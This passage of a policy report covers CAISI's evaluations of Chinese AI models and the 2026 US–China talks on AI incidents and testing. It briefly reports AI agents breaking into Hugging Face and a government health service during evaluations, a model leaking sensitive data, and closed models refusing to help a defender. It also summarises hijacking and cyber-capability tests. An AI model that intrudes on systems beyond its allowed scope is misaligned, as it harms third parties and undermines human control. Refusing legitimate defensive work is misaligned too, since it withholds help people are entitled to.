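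CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, separately objected to the cost comparison because CAISI used the prices of online services, though users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. It added that DeepSeek had recently released newer models at less than half the price. In CAISI's defence, running a large model privately also costs money, and any test must stop adding models at some point. Still, a price advantage that a rival can erase within weeks is weak evidence for a general claim that Chinese models cost more.

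Comparing downloaded weights with commercial services can also be unfair, because GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, where the developer can add filters around the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that CAISI tested Chinese models without extra safeguards to match how they would run if self-hosted, and warns that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security. Testing this way makes sense for finding out what a business gets by downloading a model, but it is less useful for judging which country's developers build safer products.

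CAISI compared DeepSeek only with American models, which is a problem especially for the political test. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also used a mostly Western baseline. It found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed consistently from those of the other models, but cautioned that Eastern baselines might change the result. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not differ this way, so the behaviour seems to depend partly on how a company deploys the model.

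*InfoOps Bench* (2026) largely avoids this problem by using 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with requests about these claims 55 percentage points less often than with benign ones. For 10 of the 19 models tested, the drop was under 10 points. This is good independent support for CAISI's finding of political censorship, though the benchmark tested a newer model and used a different method.

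### Later tests of Chinese models

Since the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI has tested several newer models. The first was Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These rates are not comparable with the September rates for DeepSeek because CAISI had expanded its question set.

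NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To compare models on a single scale, CAISI used all the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

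V4 Pro's results varied widely by subject, which a single score doesn't show. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but solved an estimated 32% of the cyber tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed as well as models only two months older. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of about five months on a set of 70 narrow cyber tasks and noted that gaps had narrowed since 2025.

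CAISI's finding on cost also changed. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek cost more than comparable US models. V4 Pro, however, was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The security results improved for at least one Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes a model from another Beijing company that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of an American model released six months earlier. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded, but the model withstood tailored attacks less well than closed US models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions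 more often than the US models did. CAISI pointed out that users who host an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway.

The same month, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders.

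CAISI's publications on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't report any test of CCP narratives, though that was the subject of the Action Plan's most specific instruction about Chinese models. CAISI's published work had moved towards capability and security, and had become part of an argument in Washington about the unit itself. The June *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites the V4 Pro evaluation alongside a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in the unit. CAISI still published its next two assessments of Chinese models in July.

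NIST lists no Chinese company, agency or university as a participant in any of these evaluations, and its publications include no reply from DeepSeek or the Chinese government. CAISI did not need their help to test open-weight models. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 with stronger safeguards, but describes this as a separate development. The two governments did not plan to exchange testing practices until 2026.

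## The return of US–China AI talks in 2026

The Trump administration reopened government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By November the two countries had agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and the US Treasury secretary expected them to compare ways of testing models. In the same months the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models and tightened its limits on AI chips.

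### Why the two governments returned to the table

After Trump's visit, the two countries agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries, as AI powers, should work together on the technology's development and governance, a broad agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, had the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors who might use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

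Bessent has given two explanations of why China was willing to talk. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that China wanted to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. He concluded that America had to stay ahead, and called China getting in front the "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By October he was putting more weight on China's own models, telling "The Axios Show" that Beijing "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic.

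Both explanations come from an American negotiator and have little evidence behind them. Anthropic reported the Kimi case in September, so the case may explain why China took the talks more seriously in the autumn, but probably not why China agreed to them in May.

The abilities of new models are a more convincing reason, and one that applied to both countries. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown how much a model could do in cybersecurity. Bessent cited it to Congress on September 15 as a step toward artificial general intelligence, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). He estimated that Chinese open-weight models had 80 or 90% of the power of American ones, but "without guardrails", and anyone could download them.

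There had also been a serious accident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team defend itself, so the team had used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). An accident like this can cross a border, and the government of the affected country may not know that it was an accident.

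### The Washington summit, September 2026

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside those consultations.

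The officials discussing AI were also negotiating tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended sending more senior people than those who went to Geneva, and a Treasury secretary and a vice premier meet that description. But looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg, and a dispute over chip controls had already weighed on the Geneva meeting. Including AI safety in trade talks makes it easier for either side to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, or to hold up one because of the other.

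Trump did not present the talks as a change of policy. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that "super intelligence", meaning AI, would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

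The gap Roytburg sees between this public posture and the private diplomacy is smaller than it looks, because a channel for reporting accidents does not require any American company to do anything before it releases a model. Trump could agree to such a channel and still refuse new guardrails.

The White House published its account of the summit late on September 25, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages on AI:

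| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

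The passages match almost clause for clause, which was not the case after Woodside or Geneva. The main difference is the name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Neither passage mentions standards or model testing, or names an agency that would take part. The list in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) doesn't mention standards either, though it includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

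The two governments also left the incident channel largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. A week after the summit, Axios still described a notification process as something Bessent planned to propose, so the September agreement was probably an agreement in principle.

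A June incident shows why the threshold for alerts matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether to report an intrusion with no known theft of personal records, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

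### Bessent's offer to compare tests

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they would also discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology. This is the closest either administration has come to offering China cooperation on something like standards. Before the Geneva talks, a US official had ruled out technical collaboration.

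The exchange of testing practices was still only an expectation, stated in a speech by one government. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing. Exchanging practices also involves much less cooperation than testing a model together, as the American and British institutes have done, and does not necessarily lead to a written specification. To create one, someone would have to submit a proposal to a body such as SC 42 and win the votes to approve it.

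Even a modest exchange could let testers agree in advance on methods, such as which prompts to use. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, for example, depended partly on whether CAISI used the developer's own mathematics prompt. Testers could also compare which dangers they test for, and how long before release they do so, without sharing the test questions.

It is less clear what the United States would present as best practice. Brown reports that in the same Axios interview, Bessent said the government's reviews of models were voluntary, though the administration reserved the right to step in if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. Trump had moved slightly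 in that direction. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* reports that he said "I don't mind guardrails" in a CBS interview released on November 8, but did not want rules that would put the United States behind China. He said China had no such restrictions, but it does regulate its AI industry.

A Chinese list of topics came closer to the usual meaning of standards. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November round discuss shared standards for classifying and grading AI risks. The two sides would first settle what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. People on the Chinese side of the negotiations had told the account that time was short in September and that specific questions would wait until November. The list is not an official agenda, but it resembles the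 plan to compare definitions in Geneva. It also addresses a gap in the incident channel, which has no common scale of severity.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

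If the account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described its scope both as "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target, and as "major military actions", which might not. He didn't define "major", and a person can be "involved" by approving a plan that a machine wrote.

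China's published account neither confirms the agreement nor contradicts Bessent. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This general appeal does not mention weapons or military decisions, and Xinhua does not present it as something the leaders agreed on. The Lima commitment was narrower but much better documented, because both governments published the same sentence afterward. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

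It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks and an emergency line, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On November 17 the round still had no separate date. The Chinese account of the summit does not mention a round, and on November 24 Caixin still described it as due that month. Officials may well have discussed AI on the sidelines in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a formal session or published any results from one.

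Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The known topics are mostly about trade. AsiaOne expects the leaders to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of the tariff truce, which runs until January 10, 2027. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could include AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who said both sides may prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade.

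### Accusations and chip controls

On September 8, about two weeks before the Washington summit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

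Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as standard, so the two governments were arguing about it directly.

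On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few.

China used economic pressure too. In June it put ten American entities, including two rare-earth companies, on an export control list and barred 46 American companies from government purchasing, Guancha reports. Yet Beijing still makes the same complaint about Washington that it made in Geneva. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the dialogue but called it contradictory for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

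Bessent denies any contradiction. He said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This argument has worked better as diplomacy than Biden's version did. The Biden administration also treated AI risk separately from chip policy, and got one meeting of officials. In 2026 the leaders met three times despite the new restrictions.

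### What happened to the policy on standards bodies

The administration did not drop its 2025 policy of countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. Neither the September passages on AI nor the reports of Bessent's speech mention this subject. NIST's testing unit changed its name to fit the new term for AI but kept its goal of US dominance in international standards, implicitly restating the policy.

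China has also continued to build its own institutions. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, with 29 countries and no major Western democracies, according to Roytburg. The 2026 talks therefore took place alongside the rivalry over who writes the rules, and settled no part of it. If testers from the two countries do start to compare methods, they will do so under a US policy that treats influence over standards as a contest.

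### The argument over talking

Supporters of the talks argue that neither country can contain some AI risks alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that "no nation can manage this alone". He proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, similarly told the same audience as Bessent that cooperation may not solve every problem, but "none can be resolved without it". Both speakers have interests at stake. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the kind of safety rules Amodei wants, and China would like fewer export controls.

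The argument that talks can prevent misunderstanding depends less on trust. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the incident channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. According to EconoTimes's summary, he warned that a technical failure could look like an attack, and that the two governments still lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a shared understanding of how to respond. So he supports the channel's purpose but doubts that it is ready. The former export control attaché Jeannette Chu has stressed a third benefit, that American officials learn where Chinese AI is strong and weak.

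The obvious risk of exchanging test methods is revealing sensitive information. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. That would avoid most of the problem but make the early exchanges less useful. The distillation dispute is a weaker reason to refuse, because companies distil a model by querying it and don't need to know how a government tests it.

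Trump is the most prominent person who thinks safety commitments could make the United States lose its lead. Nothing agreed so far would do that. Bessent made no commitment to limit the pace of development. When Axios asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down," which would leave the decision to the companies. Trump's objection would become serious if the talks moved on to binding duties before a model's release, as Abiri wants.

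The hardest objection to answer is that the governments may not comply. A government that has an embarrassing accident has a reason to keep quiet, and the other may never find out. Chan warned that distrust could hold up cooperation, and Yuyuan Tantian conceded from the Chinese side that the channel needs deadlines, a list of information to share and some consequence for failing to report. The two governments have published none of these. Amodei proposes verification, but that would require each country to let the other inspect its AI industry to some degree, and neither has offered to. For now, the channel will probably work best for incidents that the other side is going to notice anyway, where an early explanation has little downside and could prevent a dangerous mistake.
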